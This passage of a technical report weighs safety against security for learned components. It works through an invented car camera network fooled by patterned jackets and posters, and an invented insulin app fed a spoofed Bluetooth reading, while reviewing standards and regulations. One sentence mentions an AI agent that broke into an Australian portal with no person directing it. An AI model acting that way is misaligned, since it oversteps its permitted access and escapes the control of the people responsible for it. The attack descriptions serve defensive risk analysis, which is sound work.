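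These rates leave out the radar. The table below includes it, with its 0.1% ordinary miss rate and 20% attack success rate, and again assumes that the two sensors fail independently.

| Attacks, in one encounter in 10,000 | H1 per million, ordinary training | H1 per million, robust training |
|---|---|---|
| On the camera only | 1.03 | 3.01 |
| On both sensors | 7 | 5 |
| On both sensors, after attackers adapt and succeed against the robust camera 20% of the time | 7 | 7 |
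| On both sensors, after they adapt and succeed 30% of the time | 7 | 9 |

If attackers target both sensors, robust training is worthwhile once they do so in more than one encounter in 20,000. This threshold is 200 times lower than the one for the camera alone. The radar detects nearly all of the additional pedestrians that the camera misses in ordinary encounters after robust training, but only 80% of pedestrians when someone attacks the radar too.

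The advantage disappears if adaptive attackers succeed 20% of the time, so the team should not rely on a 10% success rate measured with old patterns. The result also depends on the radar detecting people whom the camera misses only after robust training. If these are mostly small children and the radar misses 1% of them, they account for 20 cases of H1 per million, and the total with robust training is 23 instead of 5.

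The calculation also counts each encounter once, however many people are hurt. If each successful attack on the camera hid a group of ten people, while ordinary misses involved one person each, the break-even rate for the camera alone would fall from about 1% to 0.1%. An attack might also cause accidents involving many cars on the same afternoon. The average would be the same if those accidents were spread over a year, but hospitals would find it much harder to cope with them all at once.

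Before accepting either network, the team should look for a design that avoids the choice. Wu and colleagues' design runs only the ordinary detector until a tracked object suddenly disappears, then activates extra detectors. In outdoor tests with a patch on a stop sign, the attack succeeded in 5.8% of frames on average, compared with 2.5% when the extra detectors ran all the time. The system could process 68.7 frames a second while the defence was inactive, compared with 5.4 when the extra detectors ran continuously. The defence can't help if the object was never detected, so it could fail when someone in a patterned jacket steps out from behind a parked van. It also doesn't address false objects, which lead to H2.

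An invented record of the decision might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conflict | Fewer successful attacks on the camera against more ordinary misses; both affect L1 |
| Decision | Keep ordinary training and add the on-demand defence if it passes track tests |
| Remaining risk | Pedestrians whom the camera never detects because of a pattern |
| Accepted by | The manager responsible for the car's safety, after hearing the network and security teams |
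| Reason to reopen | Evidence of attacks on both sensors, or a robust network that adaptive attackers deceive less than 20% of the time |
| Missing evidence | How often the radar detects the people whom the robust camera misses |

### Rules of priority and formal methods

The rule "safety first" works for the locked door if the lock protects only property, because the door should open in a fire. It doesn't settle whether to use robust training, because pedestrians can be hurt under either option. If "safety" means preventing accidents, the rule favours ordinary training, even when attacks on both sensors make that the more dangerous choice. It would also make the car stop for a robber and let the carmaker keep all footage for a tiny safety benefit.

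Always putting security first is no better than always putting safety first. Menon and Vidalis note that isolating a compromised system, a common response to a breach, can be unsafe when other systems depend on it. A more useful rule is to put preventing injuries ahead of preventing damage or disclosure, whether the cause is an accident or an attack. The team still has to judge whether a small reduction in injuries justifies a large loss of privacy.

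Formal methods are better at finding conflicts than at resolving them. Kolb and colleagues modelled the door in Event-B, a mathematical language for specifying systems, and required it to open during a fire and stay closed during a burglary. The model showed that both rules can hold only if a fire and a burglary never happen at the same time, which is unrealistic, so someone still has to choose which rule takes priority. Pekaric and colleagues mention a method that combines STPA with a NIST risk guide to detect conflicting constraints automatically.

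Other methods help with choosing between conflicting requirements. *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* models both accidental and malicious events to make this choice in a simple case, then applies the model to a pipeline. Using a probabilistic model of this kind for robust training would still require an attack rate that nobody knows.

Lotto and colleagues' method chooses only among responses that meet preset conditions, and it counts the harm from a security restriction separately from the remaining risk of attack. In their simulated power grid, removing a device's authority to give commands could itself have physical consequences. The method suits the safe stop, where the response can be as harmful as the attack. Lotto and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show a consistent improvement in control.

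A formal trade-off is most convincing when engineers can calculate how much disruption a system tolerates. *REPOSE* (Banerjee and Hasan, 2026) studies devices on which security tasks compete with control tasks for computing time. Adding security tasks has an overhead of 0.06% at 80% utilisation if the control tasks may miss a limited number of deadlines, compared with 29% if they must meet every deadline. In the braking example, engineers could work out how many late camera frames the car can tolerate and use the spare time to authenticate messages. They can't calculate how much footage of strangers the carmaker may keep, so the manager who signs the record has to make that judgement.

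## Updating a learned component after it has been certified

The manager who signs the record of a conflict accepts the risk of one version of the camera network. The tests, the hazard log and the approval for sale also describe that version. The safety team has good reason to keep it, because much of the safety evidence would not apply to a hurried replacement. But the car stays open to attack until the network is replaced, and anyone can copy an attack once it is public, so the security team has good reason to act quickly.

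### Why retraining can break what worked

When engineers fix ordinary software, they can often find the faulty line, correct it and concentrate their tests on the parts that depend on it. If a neural network overlooks a patterned jacket, there is no faulty line to correct. Retraining adjusts millions of weights, most of which also help to process other images, so the new network may behave differently in scenes without such jackets. Even training the same network twice on the same data usually produces somewhat different errors, because the process involves chance.

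A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one doesn't. In the AdROD experiments described earlier, training a detector to resist patches on stop signs caused a net regression elsewhere, making square patches on people slightly more effective. A carmaker that retested only stop signs would have missed this change.

A retrained network can miss fewer pedestrians overall yet miss some that the old one detected. Suppose the team replays 100,000 recorded encounters, and the old network misses 100 pedestrians while the new one misses 80. If only 50 of the misses are the same, retraining has fixed 50 cases and broken 30. Those 30 could include every person with an umbrella. The team should therefore compare the two networks encounter by encounter and have someone look at each new miss, which takes an hour or two for 30 recordings. The comparison can't reveal a regression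 that affects only scenes missing from the recordings.

### Ways to respond

Retraining is one of several responses to a published attack, and usually one of the slowest. The times below are invented.

| Response | Time | In the braking example | What the team has to analyse again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block or filter inputs | Days | Smooth out parts of the image that resemble the published pattern | Ordinary misses with the filter on, the delay it adds, and whether a slightly different pattern gets through |
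| Restrict where the function works | Days | Turn off braking triggered by the camera alone on motorways | The driving situations in the HARA, and whether drivers know where the function is off |
| Change the surrounding software | Weeks | Above 30 km/h, brake only gently until the radar confirms a detection | The timing of the brake command, and H1 when the radar misses someone |
| Fine-tune the network | Weeks | Train the current network further on images that contain the pattern | Every test of the network, old cases one by one, and the new data for poisoning |
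| Retrain from scratch | Months | Train a new network with the pattern in its data | The same, plus attack success rates and how often both sensors miss the same people |
| Withdraw the function | Hours to carry out | Switch off automatic braking | Injuries that the function would have prevented, and how drivers learn that it is off |

Withdrawal is last in the table because it gives up all the protection, although it may be the quickest to carry out. It makes little sense for an attack that leads to H1, because a car that misses a few more pedestrians still brakes automatically for nearly all of them, and withdrawal would leave all the braking to the driver. Withdrawal is easier to justify for an attack that leads to H2, because it ends the false braking.

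The quick responses also need testing. A filter changes every image the network receives, even though it leaves the network's weights unchanged. In the AdROD experiments, the smoothing filter reduced ordinary detections far more than adversarial training did. Restricting the function is easier to analyse because the car behaves as before wherever the function is still on, but an attacker can move to one of those streets.

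Filtering suits language models better than car vision systems. The operator of a language model can block a known trigger phrase within hours and undo the block if it causes problems. A carmaker can't describe a printed pattern as exactly, because the car's camera sees it from many angles and in different light.

### Approval before or after the change

Regulators can approve a planned change in advance or examine it once the manufacturer has made it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows advance approval for medical devices that contain AI. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), divides a plan into three parts: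 a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the manufacturer must follow the plan exactly and that changes must stay within the device's intended use. One of the guidance's examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer may retrain it to reduce false alarms if the plan covers this, but needs a new application to claim that it also predicts instability.

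The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), sets out the tests in detail. Manufacturers should compare each new version with both the last version and the original. Comparing with the original can reveal small losses that add up. If each update is allowed to lose half a percentage point of sensitivity against the last version, ten updates could lose five points without any of them failing. A manufacturer that can't resolve an update's test failure records the failure and doesn't release the update. FDA also asks how manufacturers prevent malicious changes to their data, and whether they have a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

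Cars don't fall under these rules, but a carmaker could use the same approach. Although it can't describe next year's attack, it can commit in advance to retraining on new patterns, keeping the same inputs and outputs, holding ordinary misses under a fixed limit, and comparing old cases one by one. Such a plan would avoid the wait for a new regulatory review, but the tests would still take as long.

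A separate FDA guidance from 2017, which National Law Review summarises, lets manufacturers document a change, rather than submit a new application, if the change is made solely to strengthen cybersecurity. Retraining would rarely qualify, because it can also alter the device's ordinary results.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates for vehicles. An authority first certifies the manufacturer's process for managing updates. For each update, the manufacturer then assesses whether the change affects any system covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the authority must extend that approval before the manufacturer releases the update. A new neural network for the car's camera would probably need an extension, since it influences how well the car brakes.

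A new series of amendments to the regulation became binding on 4 June 2026 for the countries that apply it (United Nations, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), the amendments update the rules on software identification numbers, known as RXSWIN. UL, a testing and certification company, explains that each number combines the relevant UN regulation with a specific software version. The number for steering, which Regulation 79 covers, begins with "RX79". An inspector can use the number to tell which approved software a car should have, but not whether that software is safe.

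A proposal from May 2026 would add provisions on software updates to other UN regulations, including Regulation 152 on automatic emergency braking in cars and vans. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that manufacturers would have to give testers information about the hardware and software that influence performance. Manufacturers could also apply for approvals that distinguish software in cars already on the road from software in new cars. This would help a carmaker that needs to fix old cars before its next model is ready.

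UL notes that a car must be able to return to its previous state if an update fails or is interrupted. This doesn't cover a network that installs correctly but misses more pedestrians, so the team needs its own criteria for reverting to the previous version. That version still has the weakness that prompted the update, and an attacker might interrupt the installation on purpose to keep a car on it.

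Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change, made after a system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial.

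An unplanned security update is therefore not automatically a substantial modification. But retraining can affect accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which are all among the requirements, so the provider has to test the new version to find out whether it needs a new assessment. The Act leaves approved road vehicles mostly to vehicle law, so Regulation 156 matters more in the braking example.

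### When the patch causes the failure

In November 2026, several large organisations had outages within a week. In an Associated Press report, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) trace several of them to updates or fixes.

| Organisation | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 11 November | Email and other workplace services | In part, a "latent defect" in a network fix that it began deploying in the summer |
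| Apple, 17 November | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update |
| US National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | An internal network for classified information | Security patches, according to the director of national intelligence |

The NSA case is the closest to the carmaker's dilemma. AI had helped to find serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. The director, Jay Clayton, said that some systems did not come back up as expected after patching. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reports three days of disruption. The government found no sign of an attack, so the patching caused the damage. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", which is compatible with Clayton's account but less specific.

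Other outages that week had different causes. A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for payment delays. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected.

These cases show that a patch can do serious damage, but not how often. Nobody has counted the updates that went smoothly in the same week, so a carmaker can't use the outages to estimate the chance that its own update will fail. The defect in the Microsoft case went unnoticed for months, so a trial of a week or two would probably have missed it.

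Delaying an update also creates risks. Grantham-Philips and colleagues mention a Google report that attackers now use language models to study security patches and work out which weaknesses they fix. Cars that haven't installed an update are then easier to attack than they were before it was released. Something similar could happen with the camera network if someone obtained the old and new versions and searched for images on which they disagree.

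### A decision for the braking example

Suppose someone publishes a pattern that hides its wearer from the camera network (all figures here are invented). The manufacturer's 100,000 cars together encounter pedestrians a million times a day. After publication, the share of encounters under attack rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and attacks on the camera still succeed 30% of the time. A retrained network would reduce that rate to 10%. The team could release it after 10 days with little testing or after 60 days with a full analysis, so the decision concerns the 50 days in between.

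The main danger of releasing early is that a regression goes unnoticed. In the last row of the table, retraining has raised the camera's rate of ordinary misses from 0.1% to 0.3%.

| Network in use | H1 per day, attacks on the camera only | H1 per day, attacks on both sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Old network | 1.3 | 61 |
| New network, working as intended | 1.1 | 21 |
| New network with the regression | 3.1 | 23 |

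If attackers target only the camera, a good update prevents 10 cases of H1 over the 50 days, while one with the regression adds 90. The early release is then worthwhile only if the chance of the regression is below 10%. If attackers can also deceive the radar, the early release is better even if the regression is certain. The first question is therefore whether a usable attack on the radar exists.

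A worse regression could reverse the second result. If the new network misses everyone with an umbrella, who account for one encounter in 10,000, and the radar misses half of them, this adds about 50 cases a day. The total is then 71, compared with 61 for the old network.

The team doesn't need 60 days to look for either problem. If ordinary misses had tripled, a replay of 100,000 recorded encounters would show about 300 misses instead of 100. The umbrella problem adds only about ten, too few to notice in the total, but comparing the two networks on each encounter would show them. A few days of this testing removes much of the risk of releasing early, and the full analysis can continue afterwards.

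The team could then send the new network to 1% of the cars. These cars have 10,000 encounters a day, so even with the tripled misses, H1 would occur among them only about once a month, too rarely to serve as a warning. The team should instead count how often the radar detects a pedestrian whom the camera has missed. That would happen about 10 times a day with a good network and 30 times a day with the regression, so a week is enough to tell them apart. If the count is normal, the team should update the other cars soon, because they are still exposed. It should keep counting for months in case of a defect like Microsoft's.

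The decision would be different if the published pattern made the network detect a pedestrian who wasn't there. The old network would then cause 300 cases of H2 a day and the retrained one 100. Braking gently until the radar confirms the detection would prevent nearly all of them, and the team could release that change without changing the network. But the radar misses 1,000 real pedestrians a day, and above 30 km/h the car would brake only gently for them too. Before choosing this fix, the team has to find out how many of those encounters happen above 30 km/h and whether gentle braking would be enough. If it would not, turning off camera-only braking on motorways is a safer first step, because a sudden stop is especially dangerous there and pedestrians are rare.

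## Checking the work against standards and law

After finishing its analysis, a carmaker may still have to convince an outside assessor that it meets the rules. No single document covers a joint safety and security analysis of a learned component, so the assessor has to combine several, and not all of them are binding. UN Regulation 155 is law in the countries that apply it. A published standard binds a manufacturer only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. A technical report is only advisory, and a draft can still change. An assessor can't reject an analysis for departing from a draft, but can use the draft to see what regulators are likely to expect.

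### General standards for safety and security

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable systems. Its second edition dates from 2010. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists the third edition as still in development after a vote that closed on 13 November 2026.

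IEC's 2025 draft of the same title requires analysts to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during the hazard and risk analysis. Beyond that stage, it sets no security requirements and refers readers to IEC 62443. But if a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable attack, the draft treats protective measures as essential throughout the system's life. Under a rule like this, a poisoned update should appear in the hazard analysis as a cause of H1, but the assessor would need a security standard to judge how well the carmaker protects its signing key.

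The draft also sorts software that uses AI into classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for class I. For class II, which needs extra methods, the draft applies only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The camera network is a learned component, so it is class II at best. But TS 22440 is also unfinished, so the new edition of IEC 61508 could come out before the document it relies on for neural networks.

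IEC 62443 is a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones, keeps safety equipment in separate zones, and grades protection by the skill and resources of the attackers it should resist. It has no method specific to learned components.

IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), is a technical report on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. CENELEC, a European standards body, confirmed the report's European edition in February 2026. The report defines a "security environment" as an area in which all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective. This is a reasonable assumption for a brake controller that accepts only authenticated messages, but not for the camera, since no known countermeasure is effective against every printed pattern. If a hazard analysis leaves out attacks on the camera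 because "security has dealt with them", an assessor should therefore not accept it.

### Cars and aircraft

ISO 26262 (2018) and ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) both require organisations to maintain communication between safety and cybersecurity staff, but neither prescribes a joint analysis or a method for machine learning. ISO/SAE 21434 takes its example scale for injuries from ISO 26262, so an assessor can easily check whether the severity ratings in the two analyses agree. If the injury from a missed pedestrian is rated S3, the highest severity, in the HARA but moderate in the TARA, one of the ratings is wrong.

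ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025), engineers at the HORIBA group, explain in *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* that it supplements ISO 26262. A development team first designs the system and sets safety requirements for each part under ISO 26262, then applies ISO/PAS 8800 to any part that uses AI. ISO/PAS 8800 covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in the AI. Poisoned labels could count as a systematic error, but the list does not mention attacks. A safety case could therefore show convincingly how rarely a car's camera system misses a pedestrian by chance, yet leave out attacks.

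ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on automated driving at levels 3 and 4, including cybersecurity where it affects safety. The car in the braking example falls outside those levels because the driver stays in charge. For a level 3 or 4 car, the assessor would still need ISO/PAS 8800 for the neural network.

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval. An authority certifies the manufacturer's process for managing cybersecurity, then examines the risk assessment and protective measures for each vehicle type. The effects manufacturers must consider include unsafe vehicle operation, so H1 and H2 belong in the risk assessment. The regulation has no separate requirements for machine learning. Wooderson and colleagues reported in August 2025 that the UN's vehicle forum was discussing rules for AI but had not settled their content or date.

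An annex to Regulation 155 lists manipulation of the information a sensor collects as a threat, and gives the example of a magnet that deceives a gearbox sensor. This entry is the best basis in the regulation for including a deceptive poster. But it concerns tampering with hardware, and the matching protection is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. Copying that measure would complete the documentation but would not reduce the risk from a poster beside the road.

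Aviation connects the two fields more closely. European rules for large aeroplanes require protection against intentional unauthorised electronic interactions that could affect safety. The industry's security process, ED-202 (DO-326 in the United States), takes the severity of each outcome from the aircraft's safety assessment. However, the process's definition of such interactions excludes physical attacks, so a pattern painted near a runway to mislead a landing camera could be left out, much like the poster. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, asks applicants to identify AI-specific security threats that affect safety in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, but this guidance is a concept paper, not a certification rule.

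### Documents on the safety and security of AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (January 2024) is the most useful published document on how attacks on AI affect safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The ISO/IEC report distinguishes malicious inputs that break the software, for example by overflowing a block of memory, from those that make a model give a wrong answer while the software works normally. Ordinary security standards cover the first kind but are not sufficient for the second. The report also mentions physical stickers that mislead a model.

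According to TR 5469, a team should evaluate how an attack would affect functional safety before deciding how much protection is appropriate. It should also analyse the possible attackers and victims. If the only possible victims are the attackers, the team may in some cases leave out protection. This exception would not cover an owner who alters the camera network, because pedestrians could be hurt.

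The report also has four criteria for test data that an assessor can apply directly:

- Every safety-relevant scenario in the hazard analysis has matching data.
- For each risk, the data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it.
- The data are large and diverse enough.
- Results stay stable under the variations that the team expects.

The last criterion is weak against attackers, who look for variations that the team did not expect. TR 5469 also acknowledges that resistance to attack can conflict with functional safety, and leaves that conflict to be resolved at the level of the whole system.

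ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, known as the TS 22440 series, will build on this report. Part 3 contains examples, and ISO/IEC's scope for it includes how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for part 1, describes requirements that teams will use together with the functional safety standard for their industry. The published scope of part 1 doesn't mention security threats, so it is unclear how much of the material on them will become a requirement.

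ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard published by January 2026, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles cover the system's life from design to end of life, and it addresses threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. It suits the labelling and update process in the braking example. But it is a security standard, so the carmaker has to work out which security failures lead to H1 or H2.

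### The EU AI Act and its supporting drafts

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Its fourth paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests measures such as backup systems. The fifth covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and requires providers to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampered pretrained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article therefore addresses both accidents and attacks, but it does not explain how to weigh a measure that reduces the risk of one while increasing the risk of the other.

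The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as lifts. Article 15 does not apply directly to approved road vehicles, but the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so the braking example could face similar duties later.

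Two draft European Standards meant to support the Act went to public enquiry in May 2026. Even a finished standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity only after the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone relying on these drafts should check their current stage first.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or prEN 18282, covers the cybersecurity of AI systems and supports Article 15(5). Other standards cover conventional cybersecurity problems, such as a guessable password on the update server. prEN 18282 has no risk management system of its own, and the provider feeds the findings from applying it into the overall risk management process for the AI system. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify the choice in the technical documentation. The assessor should read those justifications closely,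 since almost any complete defence of a camera network could be described as "not attainable".

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, deals with the overall process. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Nobody knows the probability of an attack, but a provider can work out the attack rate at which its decision would change. Suppose the carmaker in the invented example accepts at most two cases of H1 per million encounters. One already happens by chance, so the car meets the limit only if attackers target both sensors in fewer than one encounter in 60,000. The assumed rate in the example is one in 10,000, which puts the car over the limit.

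Neither draft makes the other part of its requirements. The only document that prEN 18228 incorporates in this way is a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN 18282 incorporates none. The drafts also differ in whose risk they cover. A note to the definition of cybersecurity risk in prEN 18282 refers to harm to an organisation, while prEN 18228 is explicitly not for managing risks that organisations face. A security team could therefore give a failure to detect a pedestrian a low score because the company would lose little money. Before accepting a risk value carried over from the other analysis, the assessor should check whose harm it measures.

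Terms can also change meaning between documents. TR 5469 uses "model poisoning" for malicious data added during training, which prEN 18282 calls "data poisoning". In prEN 18282, "model poisoning" means tampering with pretrained components. A team that claims to have covered model poisoning may have checked its training data, its pretrained components, or both.

### Coverage and gaps

| Document | Status at the end of 2026 | Link between safety and security | Machine learning |
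|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Second edition 2010; vote on the third closed in November 2026 | Third edition draft: consider malevolent actions in the hazard analysis | Third edition draft: needs TS 22440 for class II |
| IEC 62443 | Published series | Separate zones for safety equipment | No particular method |
| IEC TR 63069 | Published 2019; European edition confirmed 2026 | Guidance on using the two standards above together | No particular method |
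| ISO 26262 | Published 2018 | Communication with cybersecurity staff | No particular method |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Published 2021 | Communication with safety staff; shared injury scale | No particular method |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Supplements ISO 26262; main causes do not include attacks | Main subject |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Published 2025 | Cybersecurity where it affects automated driving | Use with ISO/PAS 8800 |
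| UN Regulation 155 | In force | Attacks that make the vehicle unsafe | No separate requirements |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024, advice only | Effect of an attack on safety comes before the choice of defence | Adversarial examples and poisoning |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft | Scope of part 3 includes effects of threats on safety | Main subject |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published | Security only | Poisoning and prompt injection, among others |
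| prEN 18282 | Draft; enquiry in May 2026 | Findings go into AI risk management | Attacks specific to AI |
| prEN 18228 | Draft; enquiry in May 2026 | One process for risks to people, including intentional misuse | All AI systems in scope |
| AI Act, Article 15 | In force; high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Robustness and cybersecurity in one article | Names the main attacks |

Physical attacks are the most obvious gap for the camera. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and Regulation 155 has only the entry on sensors, which matches loosely. The definition of an adversarial example in prEN 18282 requires a "small perturbation" of a normal input, so it does not cover a jacket covered in a bold pattern. The draft's definition of model evasion is broad enough to include the jacket, so a team should use that term instead.

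Authorised users and AI agents are also easy to miss. Article 15 refers to unauthorised third parties, which may not describe a mechanic with permission to install software. prEN 18228 covers these cases better because its definition of foreseeable misuse includes intentional misuse and interaction with other AI systems. That definition could include an agent like the one that broke into the Australian portal with no malicious person behind it. Such an agent fits less well in prEN 18282, which defines cybersecurity as resilience against malicious third parties. That draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but according to its contents list, it has only about a page on measures for generative AI.

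The hardest gap to close is the lack of shared acceptance criteria. prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria but does not specify an acceptable level of risk, and the car standards grade accidents and attacks on different scales. In the invented comparison of robust training, total cases of H1 per million encounters fell from seven to five. Cases from accidents rose from one to three, while cases from attacks on both sensors fell from six to two. An assessor who looked only at accidents would therefore reject the new network, and one who looked only at those attacks would approve it.

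Until a standard closes this gap, the carmaker should set limits for both the total and each part before it knows which network will pass. Otherwise the team could choose whichever criterion favours the network it already has.

### Questions for an assessor

| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| Which documents did the team follow, and which of them are binding? | A dated list with editions, draft stages and reasons for leaving documents out |
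| Do the safety and security analyses describe the same car and rate the same injury equally? | The scope sheet and the cross-check between HARA and TARA |
| Who analysed attacks that never touch the car's electronics? | Entries for the jacket and the poster, each with a responsible team |
| Did the team consider owners, mechanics, contractors and AI agents? | The list of attackers, and the rejected attacks with reasons |
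| Where did the data, labels and pretrained model come from? | Provenance records for each version of the network |
| Did the testers know the defences and try to get around them? | A test report with their access, time and tools, and what counted as one attempt |
| At what attack rate would the decision change? | The calculation, with measured values kept apart from assumptions |
| Who accepted a measure that helps against attacks but causes accidents, or the reverse? | The signed record of the conflict and the remaining risk |
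| Does the evidence describe the network that is now in the cars? | The hash of the tested file and the comparison with the previous version |
| What would make the team reopen its analysis? | The list of triggering events and the date of the last review |

The records can be complete even if nobody has joined the safety and security work. The assessor can check for this by tracing one attack through the file. For the patterned jacket, the trail should lead from L1 and H1 to the feasibility rating, the test with the radar under attack, the decision about robust training, and the version now on the road. If the safety team says the jacket is in the TARA and the security team says it belongs under ISO 21448, they have not yet done a joint analysis, even if each team has met its own standard.

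## Cybersecurity in the risk management of AI medical devices

Makers of medical devices start from one standard, ISO 14971, which covers all the risks a device poses to people, including those from weak security. Carmakers, by contrast, have to combine several documents to cover accidents and attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices.

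This section uses an invented glucose system, modelled on one in *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026). A meter measures a patient's blood glucose and sends the reading to a phone by Bluetooth. The phone passes it to a model in the cloud, which returns an insulin dose for the patient to inject. All the system's figures are also invented.

### Probability, severity and exploitability

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In the final draft of its guidance on machine learning for medical devices, ISO (2026) warns that general AI standards define risk differently, as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives.

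The manufacturer identifies hazards and hazardous situations, estimates and evaluates the risks, and reduces those that are too high. It then weighs the overall remaining risk against the device's benefits and keeps monitoring the device after it is sold. In ISO 14971, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as insulin, and a hazardous situation is one in which someone is exposed to it, such as a patient injecting too much. H1 and H2 in the braking example are closer to hazardous situations than to hazards.

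An annex to the standard splits the probability of harm into the probability that the hazardous situation occurs and the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose 100,000 patients take four readings a day, and one reading in 100,000 is much too high by accident. That causes four overdoses a day. If 5% of them do serious harm, one patient is seriously harmed every five days on average.

An attack is another way to bring about a hazardous situation, so it affects the first probability. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains that neither historical data nor modelling can give the likelihood of a security incident. Security analysts therefore rate exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a vulnerability, much as carmakers rate attack feasibility. Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer can either assume the worst case or justify a lower rating for the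 device's whole life. FDA expects exploitability to rise over time, so many more people may later be able to exploit a weakness that a professional tester can exploit today.

The team can still estimate the second probability, but it shouldn't reuse the value from the accidental case. An attacker can choose to falsify the reading just before the patient goes to sleep, when nobody will notice the symptoms. The chance of serious harm might then be 20% instead of 5%.

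### Two assessments that exchange results

FDA recommends separate assessments of safety risk and security risk because the two differ in the range of possible harm and in the factors that analysts rate. For example, a security risk assessment can include damage to the manufacturer's reputation, which does not belong in an assessment of patient safety.

Two documents from AAMI, a US association for medical technology, explain how to connect security and safety assessments. The technical report AAMI TIR57 describes the security process and its links to the safety process in both directions. The standard ANSI/AAMI SW96 sets requirements for managing security risk, using the ISO 14971 framework.

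In the glucose system, the security team would send the safety team every attack that could harm a patient, along with its exploitability. The safety team would return the severity of the harm, so that the security team knows which data most need protection. The teams would also share their protective measures so that both can look for conflicts. FDA asks manufacturers to describe in their applications how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment, which lets a reviewer check that transfer as well as the security and safety files.

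The threat model, a structured description of possible attacks and defences, must include assumptions about the device's environment. FDA recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. Manufacturers should treat known vulnerabilities as reasonably foreseeable risks, and remove any that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as already being exploited.

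Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is binding, unlike FDA's guidance. It applies to devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack, which would include the glucose system. Makers of these devices must have a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities after sale and processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity.

### One falsified reading

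Suppose the model aims for a glucose level of 120 mg/dL, and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's level by 50. The recommended dose is then:

dose = (reading − 120) / 50

The patient's true level is 120, so the correct dose is zero. An attacker changes the reading to 220, and the model recommends two units. By the same rule, two units would lower the true level to about 20. Anything below 54 is clinically serious.

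| Stage | Entry | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The app accepts readings from any device that imitates the meter | Security |
| Attack | Someone within Bluetooth range sends 220 in place of 120 | Security |
| Exploitability | High, because the attack needs only cheap equipment and a published program | Security |
| Effect on the model | It recommends two units instead of none | Both |
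| Hazardous situation | The patient injects two units too many | Safety |
| Harm | Severe hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can cause unconsciousness or death | Safety |

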